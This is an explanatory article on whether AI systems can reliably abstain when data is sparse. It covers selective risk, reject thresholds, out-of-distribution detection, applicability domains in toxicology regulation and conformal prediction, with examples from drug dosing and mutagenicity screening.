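# Can AI systems reliably abstain in high-stakes domains where data is sparse?

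## What does it mean for an AI system to abstain, and when is data sparse?

An AI system abstains when it withholds a definite answer because its support for one is too weak. It may return nothing, pass the query to a person, or flag that it cannot support an answer. A chatbot that refuses to give bomb-making instructions is not abstaining in this sense, because it refuses on policy grounds, regardless of how well it could have answered. Research on abstention goes back to pattern-recognition work in the 1950s. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) attributes the recent revival of interest to the spread of machine learning into new uses. In some of these, such as medical diagnosis and engineering, a wrong prediction can do serious harm.

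Tacrolimus, which keeps the immune system from attacking a transplanted kidney, is hard to dose because the gap between too little and too much is narrow and patients eliminate the drug at very different speeds. Doctors therefore estimate each patient's exposure from two or three blood samples and adjust the dose. Software can make that estimate and predict the effect of a different dose. Suppose a patient has a liver disease that nobody in the training data had. The software can recommend a dose that turns out right, recommend one that turns out wrong, or decline to recommend one. If it declines, a pharmacist might order more blood samples and start with a low dose. Most predictive models cannot decline, because they return a number for any input.

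That number can be badly wrong with no outward sign. In *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing*, Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues (2026) simulated transplant patients so that the true exposure at every dose was known. One published neural model had a typical error of about 12% at the dose a patient was already taking and about 60% at a dose the patient had not yet taken. A doctor who checked the model only against current doses would have had no reason to distrust it.

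### Answer rate and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe an abstaining system as a pair: a model *f*, which assigns an answer to every input, and a selection function *g*, which decides whether to release that answer. Such a pair is a selective predictor. Two numbers describe its behaviour. The answer rate is the share of queries it answers, or the average of *g* over all queries. Selective risk is the error rate among the queries it chose to answer:

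selective risk = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y) · *g*(X)] / E[*g*(X)]

Here X is the query, Y is the true answer, ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over the population of queries. Much of the literature calls the answer rate "coverage". Statisticians also use that word for the probability that a prediction set, a range or list of values given instead of a single answer, contains the truth.

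The selection function is usually a threshold on a confidence score. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the standard method. It ranks the test cases by the model's confidence, keeps the top fraction, defers the rest, and counts the errors among those kept. Ten invented cases show how this works.

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Answer rate if the system stops here | Selective risk |
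|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.92 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.88 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.81 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.74 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.66 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.58 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.51 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

A system that answers all ten cases is wrong on 40% of them. If it stops after the seventh, selective risk falls to 14%, but three people get no answer. To reach zero, it has to stop after the third, because case 4 is a confident mistake. Any threshold strict enough to exclude that mistake also excludes the three correct answers that follow it.

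The share of questions a system answers and its accuracy on those questions have to be read together. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that a system that rejects everything makes no errors. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. As a share of all questions, the first model gives 0.05% wrong answers and 4.95% correct ones, while the second gives 8% wrong and 72% correct. These figures don't show that the first model is better at judging when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Even withholding answers at random would reduce the number of wrong answers.

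### Where to set the threshold

C. K. Chow gave the classic answer in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In its simplest form, a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and an abstention costs *d*, somewhere between the two. Let *p* be the probability of the most likely answer. Giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and giving any other answer costs at least as much. Abstaining costs *d* whatever the truth is. So abstaining is cheaper when *d* < 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

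abstain when *p* < 1 − *d*.

If *d* = 0.3, an abstention is 30% as bad as an error, and the system should answer whenever it is at least 70% sure. If *d* = 0.02, one error is as bad as fifty abstentions, and the threshold rises to 98%. When there are only two possible answers, the likelier one always has a probability of at least one half, so a system with *d* above 0.5 never abstains. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a penalty for abstaining that varies with the input, which suits a hospital where a pharmacist is harder to reach at three in the morning than at noon.

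In the table, a system with a bar of 70% gives seven answers, one of them wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each error and 0.3 for each abstention, its total is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, compared with 4 for answering everything and 3 for answering nothing. If the penalty for abstaining is only 0.02, a system with a bar of 98% gives one answer, for a total of 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. Answering everything would still total 4, but answering nothing would total 0.20, so when errors are penalized this heavily relative to abstentions, a mediocre model is barely more useful than one that never answers.

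Many users would rather not assign a penalty to abstention. They can instead set the highest selective risk they will accept and maximize the answer rate within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) presents this formulation alongside Chow's.

Chow's proof assumes that the probabilities are correct, but real systems have only estimates. Calibration is a weaker property that is easier to test. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration alone does not make a system good at choosing when to abstain. A model that assigned 80% to every patient and was right about 80% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help in choosing which patients to answer for. Chow's rule does not need every probability to be exact, but it does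 need the estimates to be accurate near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that with an abstention cost of 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, since both exceed the threshold of 0.8. For *d* = 0.02 the threshold is 98%, so the system has to distinguish 97% from 99%, which takes a lot of data.

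Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that where two classes overlap, a classifier may overestimate the probability of one and underestimate that of the other. A single threshold then accepts some answers that should be rejected and rejects others that should be accepted. Moving the threshold can't fix both errors, but giving each class its own threshold does. On radar and optical images of English farmland with five types of ground cover, this method beat Chow's single threshold at every rejection rate up to 20%. The comparison somewhat favours the method with more thresholds, because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same pixels they used for scoring. Setting five thresholds also takes more labelled examples than setting one, so the method is hardest to use where data is sparse.

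### Noise and missing data

A confidence of 50% can come from randomness in the world, called aleatoric uncertainty, or from a lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty, which more information can reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can resolve only the second, by checking a dictionary.

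The source of a system's uncertainty may not matter if the system has to answer, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that it becomes important once the system can decline or ask for more data. For example, when Maurel and colleagues retrained the failing model on simulated tacrolimus patients seen at two different doses and gave it more patient details, its error at an untried dose dropped from about 60% to about 16%. Most of the original error was therefore due to missing information that more data could supply. Hendrickx and colleagues similarly distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, from novelty rejection, where the query is too unlike the training examples. Chow's rule by itself handles only ambiguity because it uses the model's top probability, which may be 0.99 even when the query is far from the training data.

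Whether uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance depends on what one measures. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a new measurement may reduce uncertainty that more data of the same kind would not. Dosing of the blood thinner warfarin is an example. According to *Cardiovascular precision medicine*, widely used algorithms that set the starting dose from a patient's genes leave out several variants relevant to people of African ancestry. Without those variants, differences between such patients look like noise. *Ethnic Diversity and Warfarin Pharmacogenomics* reports that in the COAG trial, Black patients on gene-guided doses spent 8.3 percentage points less time in the safe range than those on doses set by ordinary clinical criteria. Abstaining from gene-guided dosing for these patients would have meant using the clinical criteria, which worked better for them.

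Some researchers think that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty confuses more than it explains. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that the two terms are used for several distinct quantities. They propose measuring uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action in the decision at hand, then asking how much new data would reduce it. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) gives an example of the confusion. If a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each certain of a different answer, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when measured by disagreement between the models, but close to zero when measured by how many models remain. Disagreement is surely the better guide for abstention, since one of the two confident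 answers has to be wrong.

### Three kinds of sparse data

A dataset can be enormous and still hold almost no cases similar to a particular query. Training makes this worse because it minimises average error, so common cases dominate. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025) points out that a rare genetic syndrome or an unusual drug response may account for under 1% of patients. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) describes a drug recommender that looks up similar past patients. Its developers manually reviewed its 23 worst results. In nine of them, the diagnosis appeared fewer than three times in the bank of past cases, and the system proposed generic drugs and missed the specific one. Its performance recovered as similar cases accumulated.

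Even when a model has plenty of training data, it may have a small calibration set, the labelled cases that developers keep out of training and use to set the threshold. *A machine learning framework for precision dosing of daptomycin* trained models for an antibiotic on 90,000 simulated patient profiles, drawn from nine published models, and validated the result on 39 real patients. In the 20 with infections but no kidney replacement therapy, its average error was 23.5%, against 58.1% for existing methods. This is encouraging, but 39 patients are too few to show that a system meets a 98% bar. If a system errs on 5% of such patients, a sample of 39 will contain no errors about one time in seven. The ten-case table is also too small to judge calibration. Its average confidence is 80% and only six answers are right, which looks like overconfidence, but a perfectly calibrated system would get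 six or fewer right in about one batch in ten. Small samples are common in this field. *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?*, a systematic review of drugs with narrow safety margins, found that many models came from a single centre or country and that only some had been validated externally.

Some regimes have no cases at all. Maurel and colleagues trained two neural models on simulated patients who had received 400 or 800 mg of a drug, then asked both about a first dose of 1,200 mg. One was off by 7.5% and the other by 91.0%. Their errors on four other new dosing schedules, 8.3% and 13.8% respectively, had given little indication of so large a gap. The training data could not have settled which model to trust at 1,200 mg. The better model differed in its built-in assumption that each dose adds to the amount of drug in the body in proportion to its size. *The frame problem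 in quantitative practice* (2026) treats this sort of doubt as a separate category, ontological uncertainty, which concerns whether the variables and the class of model are adequate. More cases of the old kind do not reduce it. A review of inhaled medicines, *Intelligence-enabled smart inhalable biomaterials for chronic inflammatory airway diseases*, recommends an explicit "do not predict" output in such situations, for instance when a model trained only on polymer particles is given a particle made of lipids.

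### What "reliably" would require

A system that abstains reliably is rarely wrong when it answers, and it answers often enough to be useful. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) defines success in selective prediction the same way. A system can answer the right share of questions and still be wrong about which ones to answer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to decide, before attempting a mathematics problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, almost exactly the 81.8% it was able to solve, but it made the wrong choice on 21% of the problems.

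An average score also doesn't show which mistakes a system makes. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on questions about common painkillers, some of which left out a key fact such as the time of the last dose. Two older models had nearly the same accuracy, 53.0% and 54.3%, but one approved 14.0% of the doses that the benchmark's rules prohibit and the other approved 48.2%.

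The hardest requirement is to keep risk low and the answer rate useful in the cases where errors do the most harm, which are often rare. Suppose a system gives answers for 1,000 patients and is wrong about ten. Its selective risk is 1%, even if those ten were the only patients with a rare disease. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a patient wants to know how far to trust the result in her own case, and the average over other patients is of little use for that. If the system had abstained on all ten, its selective risk would be zero and its answer rate 99%, but it would have given no help to the patients whose doctors were most likely to need it. How those patients fared would depend on the fallback, which is whatever takes over when the system abstains.

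## How can a model detect that a query lies outside its data?

A system can abstain on patients with a rare disease only if some number, computed without knowing the right answer, distinguishes them from other patients. For models that output a class or a number, researchers mainly use four such signals: the probability of the top class, disagreement within a group of models, the variance of a Gaussian process, and distance or density relative to the training data. A small invented dataset shows how differently these signals behave.

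Suppose a chemist describes 80 chemicals by one number, *x*, which measures how readily each dissolves in fat. Forty of them lie evenly between 0 and 4 and forty between 7 and 10, which leaves a gap from 4 to 7. Chemicals well below 2 are harmless, those well above 2 are toxic, and around 2 the two kinds mix. The chemist fits a logistic curve, a standard classifier for two classes, and obtains

probability of toxicity = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(*x* − 2))).

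Refitting the curve on five random resamples of the 80 chemicals gives five versions that differ only in the boundary, which ranges from 1.8 to 2.2. Chemicals near 5.5 are harmless because of a mechanism that none of the 80 shares, but the chemist doesn't know this.

| Query | Top class probability | Probability of toxicity across the five versions | Distance to the nearest training chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
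| *x* = 2, where the classes mix | 50% | 40% to 60% | under 0.1 |
| *x* = 5.5, in the gap | 99.9% | 99.86% to 99.94% | 1.5 |
| *x* = 20, far outside | over 99.99% | over 99.99% in all five | 10 |

### What each signal picks up

The top class probability, often called maximum softmax probability after the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, reflects how far a query lies from the boundary between classes. It flags the query at 2, where the chemist has plenty of data, and passes the one at 5.5, where the chemist has none and the answer is wrong. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes the same failure in image classifiers, where a picture can differ from the training pictures in ways that barely change the top probability.

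An ensemble is a group of models trained on different samples of the data or from different random starting points. The usual measure takes the uncertainty of the members' average prediction, its entropy, and splits it into an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement between them.

If two models in an ensemble both give a 50% chance of toxicity, all of the uncertainty is within their individual predictions, whereas if one gives 0% and the other 100%, all of it comes from their disagreement. But disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. The chemist's five curves disagree most at 2 and hardly at all in the gap between 4 and 7, because every logistic curve with its boundary near 2 is close to 100% by 5.5. Five neural networks might diverge in the gap because they can fit more flexible curves. How much they diverged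 would depend on the kind of network and how the chemist trained it, since the gap contains no data to constrain them.

A Gaussian process predicts a number, such as the dose at which a chemical becomes toxic, and attaches a variance to it. It starts from an assumption about how similar the outputs for two chemicals should be, given the distance *d* between them. A common choice sets their correlation at e^(−*d*²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ controls how quickly the similarity fades. For a query *x*\*, leaving measurement noise aside,

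variance = *k*(*x*\*, *x*\*) − **k**\*ᵀ **K**⁻¹ **k**\*.

Here *k*(*x*\*, *x*\*) is the variance before any data come in, **k**\* lists the covariances between the query and each training chemical, and **K** holds the covariances among the training chemicals. The subtracted term is the amount by which the training data reduce the variance. It shrinks to zero as the query moves away from the training chemicals, so at 20, where the logistic curve is most confident, the Gaussian process has returned to its starting uncertainty.

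In the gap, the standard deviation depends heavily on ℓ. Calculated from only the two chemicals at the gap's edges, it is 89% of its starting value at 5.5 if ℓ = 1, but 17% if ℓ = 3. The chemist can estimate ℓ from the data, but only by assuming that toxicity varies as smoothly inside the gap as outside it, which is false here. The formula also contains no measured doses, so once ℓ is fixed, the variance is the same whether two neighbouring chemicals have similar or very different results.

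Distance to the nearest training chemical flags the queries at 5.5 and 20 but not the one at 2, where the curve is no better than a coin toss. Distance is easy to define with one variable, but an image has many thousands of pixel values, and most of the differences between two images don't matter. Researchers therefore often measure distance in feature space, using the internal values that a network computes just before its final layer. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a query lies from the centre of each class, in units of that class's spread. Because it reduces each class to a centre and a spread, it can miss a gap in the data. The average toxic chemical in the chemist's data has an *x* of about 6.6, which is inside the gap. By this measure, the query at 5.5 lies about 0.4 standard deviations from the centre of the toxic class, while a training chemical at 10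 lies 1.2 away.

A density model avoids that mistake by estimating how common each kind of input is, so it can assign a low value to the gap. This works well in one dimension, but it failed in a surprising way on images.

### Two failures found in 2018

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, are almost always highly confident far from their data. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one on unchanged. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains in its account of the proof that such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function, *f*(*x*) = *Vx* + *a*, within each. A straight line leading away from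 the data eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the difference between the scores of the top two classes generally grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes, a difference of 1 gives the top class a probability of 73%, 5 gives 99.3%, and 10 gives 99.995%.

A patient's weight typed in grams instead of kilograms could put a query that far out. Images are less exposed because pixel values have a maximum, as the survey notes. Hein and colleagues also proposed training the network to give low confidence on inputs far from the data, and they report that this barely affected performance on ordinary images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class and proves that, far enough from the data, its probability dominates those of the original classes. Both fixes deal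 with the query at 20, but the query at 5.5 is harder because it lies between training cases and close to many of them.

The failure of density models was more surprising because many researchers had considered them the safe alternative. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of generative model, which learn how probable each image is, on a standard set of photographs of dogs, trucks and other common subjects. The models assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to images like those they had trained on. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the new images are simpler than the training images.

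Coin tosses show how a foreign input can be more probable than a normal one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. Yet practically every real run has around 600 heads, because there are so many more such sequences. A detector that flagged only improbable sequences would therefore miss 1,000 straight heads. Nalisnick and colleagues' follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), proposed testing whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, so that unusually high values are flagged as well as unusually low ones. This test detected the foreign images in several cases where likelihood alone had failed. The problem persists in newer generative models. In 2025, a diffusion transformer,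 a modern image generator, failed to detect foreign images from its own training loss.

### What recent tests find

The simplest signal is the probability a model gives its top class. According to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), careful evaluations have found that more elaborate scores rarely predict errors better than this probability and its close variants. The paper also cites a benchmark on medical images under changed conditions, in which no single score was best throughout.

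*ShiftGuard* (2026) tested whether feature distance adds anything to confidence in a ten-class image classifier. The classifier was overconfident, with an average top probability of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4% on the images used to fit the scores. But its confidence still ranked its errors better than feature distance did, and combining the two did worse than confidence alone. The most common errors were dogs classified as cats (67 images) and cats classified as dogs (66). Many of these were probably ordinary pictures, close to both the training data and the boundary between the two classes, which may explain why feature distance was less useful than confidence.

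Shin and Kim found features more useful. Their method estimates how typical an image's features are for its predicted class, after removing the part that confidence already reflects. It matched or beat the top class probability in 382 of 385 combinations of network and changed conditions, across five networks. The gains were largest where the top class probability worked worst, which may explain why *ShiftGuard*, with a fairly accurate classifier and one run, found none. However, Shin and Kim were testing their own method, and many of the 382 results were small improvements or ties.

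### Unfamiliar and wrong are different properties

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores won't solve the problem, because neither a classifier's confidence nor its features give the probability that an input came from a different distribution from the training data. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs learns what separates cats from dogs, but nothing in its training requires it to learn what separates both from aeroplanes. Its confidence measures how strongly it favours one known label over the other, and its features show whether an input is unusual in the respects that help tell cats from dogs.

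Researchers trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, on which it reached 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. When a dog was paired with a familiar picture, the Mahalanobis distance rated the dog as less familiar only 53.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the researchers also trained a simple linear classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and foreign features. Even with these labels, which no real detector has, the classifier couldn't fully separate the harder foreign images from the familiar ones. The network had discarded some of the information that any detector would need to identify those images.

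Confidence was also a poor way to detect foreign pictures. Li and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar ImageNet pictures passed, but on average across 14 models, more than 60% of foreign pictures passed too. The models also had low confidence on familiar pictures that showed several objects and so had more than one correct label.

The usual fixes all had drawbacks. Ensembles and related methods measure uncertainty about which model is right, and that uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, whether or not foreign inputs exist. In one experiment, detection got worse with more training data. Training a network to be unsure on a set of foreign images helped it detect most other foreign sets, but reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of pictures it should have recognised. Another attempt gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines a third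 class, "other", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The classifier learned to put bottles and cans there, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Using a very large network pretrained on images from across the internet reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

An abstaining system, though, needs to avoid wrong answers, and many unfamiliar queries have easy answers. If toxicity continues to rise with *x*, the chemist's curve is right about a chemical at 12, even though the training data contain nothing like it, and wrong about half the chemicals at 2. In *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017) expected closeness to the decision boundary to predict errors better than distance from the training data, and cited an earlier comparison on a single chemical dataset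 that found this. On that view, uncertainty about the label is close to what an abstaining system should measure. Li and colleagues themselves say that many applications need models that cope with unfamiliar inputs, such as scans from another hospital, more than models that flag them.

This defence of confidence fails when the right answer is not among the model's options. A classifier trained on ten diseases is wrong about every patient with an eleventh, so every such unfamiliar case is also an error. Li and colleagues found confidence least dependable in these cases.

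*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates inputs outside the conditions a system was designed for, inputs inside those conditions that the training data didn't represent, and inputs that the data did represent but the model failed to learn, such as a traffic sign. Measuring distance from the data can't reveal the third kind of failure, because the training data include similar inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking the model's internal state. Researchers identify the internal features that a landing system relies on to make its estimate, such as those that respond to meaningful parts of the scene. If those features are absent for a given image, the system discards the estimate, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident. This comes closer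 to testing whether the model has grounds for its answer, but it still wouldn't catch the chemical at 5.5, whose one feature is present and normal, and which is harmless for a reason the model can't represent.

Another argument for abstaining on unfamiliar queries, even if most of the answers would be right, is that nobody has measured the error rate on them. Toxicologists have built rules around this argument and have since collected enough laboratory results to check it.

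### Domains of applicability in toxicology

In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for validating models that predict a chemical's properties, including its hazards, from its structure. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) call for "a defined domain of applicability" because, according to the explanatory note, such models are reliable only for certain kinds of structure, physical property and mechanism.

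Developers define the domain in various ways, some of which miss gaps in the training data. The simplest is a box. *Developing predictive models for µ opioid receptor binding* takes the lowest and highest training value of each descriptor, a number that summarises a feature of a molecule, and counts a chemical as inside if all its values fall within those ranges. The chemist's box would run from 0 to 10 and include the whole gap. *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* uses leverage, a measure of how far a chemical lies from the centre of the training data after allowing for the spread of the descriptors. The centre of the chemist's 80 chemicals is 5.25, so a query at 5.5 would have almost the lowest leverage possible. A nearest-neighbour rule detects the gap. *ERβ-Score*, a model for finding breast cancer drugs, compares each compound with its five most similar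 training compounds and sets the cut-off at the similarity score that 5% of the training compounds fall below.

Such a cut-off fixes how many familiar compounds fall outside it but does not directly measure error. Klingspohn and colleagues describe an alternative in which modelers measure how the error rate changes with distance and put the border where the error rate passes a tolerable level. This method requires enough tested compounds at each distance. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* likewise describes sorting test compounds into bins by their distance from the training data, which shows where performance drops and which new experiments might help.

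The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) tells assessors to set aside a prediction for a compound outside the model's domain unless there is a valid justification, for example that a laboratory test is technically impossible and the regulator still needs a number. For compounds near the border, assessors look at how the model performed on similar chemicals. Annex XI of REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, allows a model's result to replace a test only if the substance falls inside the domain. EU law on biocides is stricter in that a model may indicate that a danger is present but not that it is absent, according to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).

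The most detailed procedure covers drug impurities. Manufacturing leaves traces of other chemicals in a medicine, and some could damage DNA and cause cancer. Under international guidelines, a company can screen an impurity with two models, one built from experts' rules and one from statistics. If both results are negative, the impurity needs no further testing. If the impurity falls outside one model's domain, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) requires further assessment before the company can treat it as harmless. An expert may compare the impurity with similar chemicals that laboratories have tested, examine whether its structure could react with DNA, or run another model. If doubt remains, the company can carry out an Ames test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, or assume that the impurity is mutagenic and limit the amount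 in the drug.

These cases are common. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) cites an analysis of drugs approved in 2016 and 2017 in which 18% of impurities had an out-of-domain result. The *COM guidance statement (G11)* (UK Committee on Mutagenicity, 2026) recommends expert review for such chemicals and cites a study in which review overturned 75% of out-of-domain calls, so most of the abstentions ended in a definite answer without a new experiment.

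### How well the domain predicts error

Many studies report that errors are more frequent outside the domain, but often on very few compounds. *Odor-Sight*, which predicts whether molecules have a smell, was wrong about 9.2% of 380 compounds inside its domain and 15.0% of 40 outside. The second figure is only six errors, and six or more would occur about one time in six even if the domain made no difference. Given one active and one inactive compound, *ERβ-Score* ranked the active one higher 87% of the time inside the domain and 41% outside, which is worse than guessing, but only 23 compounds were outside. In *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data*, the typical error more than doubled outside the domain, but four of the 13 compounds outside were there because the model's errors on them were large, so the comparison is partly circular.

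Amberg and colleagues had far more data. Pharmaceutical companies ran the two kinds of model on 15,886 of their own chemicals, most of which the developers had not used to build the models, and compared the predictions with Ames test results. Of these chemicals, 17.25% were mutagenic.

| Statistical model | Rule-based model | Chemicals | Mutagenic in the Ames test |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative | negative | 7,978 | 8.1% |
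| out of domain | negative | 2,027 | 11.8% |
| out of domain | out of domain | 1,558 | 11.8% |
| out of domain | positive | 296 | 36.2% |
| positive | positive | 1,253 | 59.7% |

Being out of domain signals a modest extra risk, since the difference between 11.8% and 8.1% is too large to be chance in samples of this size. According to EMA's guidance, a mutagen is unlikely to fall outside a model's domain because chemists understand well which structures react with DNA. Yet about one in eight or nine out-of-domain compounds were mutagenic, which is below the average for the whole collection but not negligible.

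The statistical model's probability separated these chemicals into mutagenic and non-mutagenic better than the domain did. Among those that the statistical model placed out of domain and the rule-based model called negative, 8.8% were mutagenic when the statistical model gave a probability below 0.2, and 17.1% when it gave one between 0.2 and 0.4. So a company that discards every out-of-domain output loses useful information. It is uncertain how far this holds for other chemicals. In *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data*, Friesacher (2025) found that pronounced changes in the data impaired popular uncertainty estimates for models of this kind.

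The same figures show how much a domain check leaves undetected. If a laboratory tested all 3,585 chemicals that had no positive or indeterminate result and were out of domain for at least one model, it would find about 420 mutagens. It would miss about 650 more among the chemicals that both models called negative inside their domains. Some of those may reflect the Ames test itself, whose results vary between repetitions by about as much as the models' error rate. The rest are model errors that the domain check did not flag.

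## What do statistical guarantees on abstention promise?

A domain check does not come with an error rate. Amberg and colleagues could measure one for theirs only because companies had already run the Ames test on thousands of chemicals. Statistical guarantees also depend on comparing a model's predictions with known results. A developer runs a finished model on a calibration set and uses the results to choose a threshold that keeps some error rate below a limit. This works for any model, and the developer needs to assume only that the calibration cases are statistically like the cases the model will meet in use. But different methods limit different error rates, and the best-known method limits one that is a poor measure of errors among the answers an abstaining system gives.

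### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, returns a prediction set instead of a single answer, and the user chooses how often the set may miss the truth. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Given *n* calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate α, it works as follows.

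1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits a case badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the label.
2. Compute this score for the true label of each calibration case.
3. Sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it *q*.
4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible label and return all the labels that score *q* or less.

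Suppose a hospital has 19 calibration patients and tolerates a miss rate of 10%. Since 20 × 0.9 = 18, *q* is the 18th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives bacterial pneumonia 60%, viral pneumonia 25%, heart failure 10% and a blood clot 5%, the set contains the two pneumonias. A system that answers only when the set contains a single diagnosis would abstain.

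The method also works when the model predicts a number, such as a patient's exposure to a drug. The score is then the size of the model's error, and the prediction set is an interval that extends *q* above and below the prediction.

### Why the set usually contains the truth

The proof requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Random draws from one population are exchangeable, but last year's patients and a new patient at a different hospital may not be. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives calibration cases unequal weights to correct for some differences of this kind.

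Take the 19 calibration scores and add the score of the new patient's true diagnosis, which nobody knows yet. If the 20 cases are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 places in the ranking. The set contains the truth exactly when the new score is no higher than *q*, and that happens exactly when it is among the lowest 18 of the 20. The probability is 18/20, or 90%. In general,

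P(set contains the truth) = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up raises the coverage by less than 1/(*n* + 1), so the sets are not much larger than they need to be. The formula uses *n* + 1 because it counts the new case along with the *n* calibration cases. With 20 calibration patients, a developer who took the 18th score, 90% of the way up the list, would get a coverage of 18/21, or 86%. The formula gives the 19th score, for a coverage of 19/21, or just over 90%.

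This argument doesn't assume that the model is accurate. A useless model still meets the 90% guarantee, but its sets are larger. If the scores are random noise and there are ten possible diagnoses, each set will list about nine on average.

The 90% is an average over new cases and over draws of the calibration set. It is not guaranteed for a particular case or calibration set (*Design-based conformal prediction*, 2023). A hospital has only one calibration set, so its long-run coverage may be somewhat above or below 90%, by a larger margin when it has few labelled cases. Like selective risk, the average can also hide failures on a rare disease. If 10% of patients have the disease, a system can reach exactly 90% coverage with prediction sets that always miss it and always include the correct diagnosis for everyone else.

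### Coverage does not limit errors among answered cases

Suppose a hospital runs this method on 1,000 patients and gets the following results.

| Prediction set | Patients | Sets that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|
| several labels | 800 | 800 |
| one label | 200 | 100 |
| all | 1,000 | 900 |

The prediction sets have 90% coverage, as promised. But a doctor can't treat a list of diagnoses as an answer, so the hospital lets the system answer only when the set contains a single diagnosis. The system then answers 20% of cases, and half of those answers are wrong.

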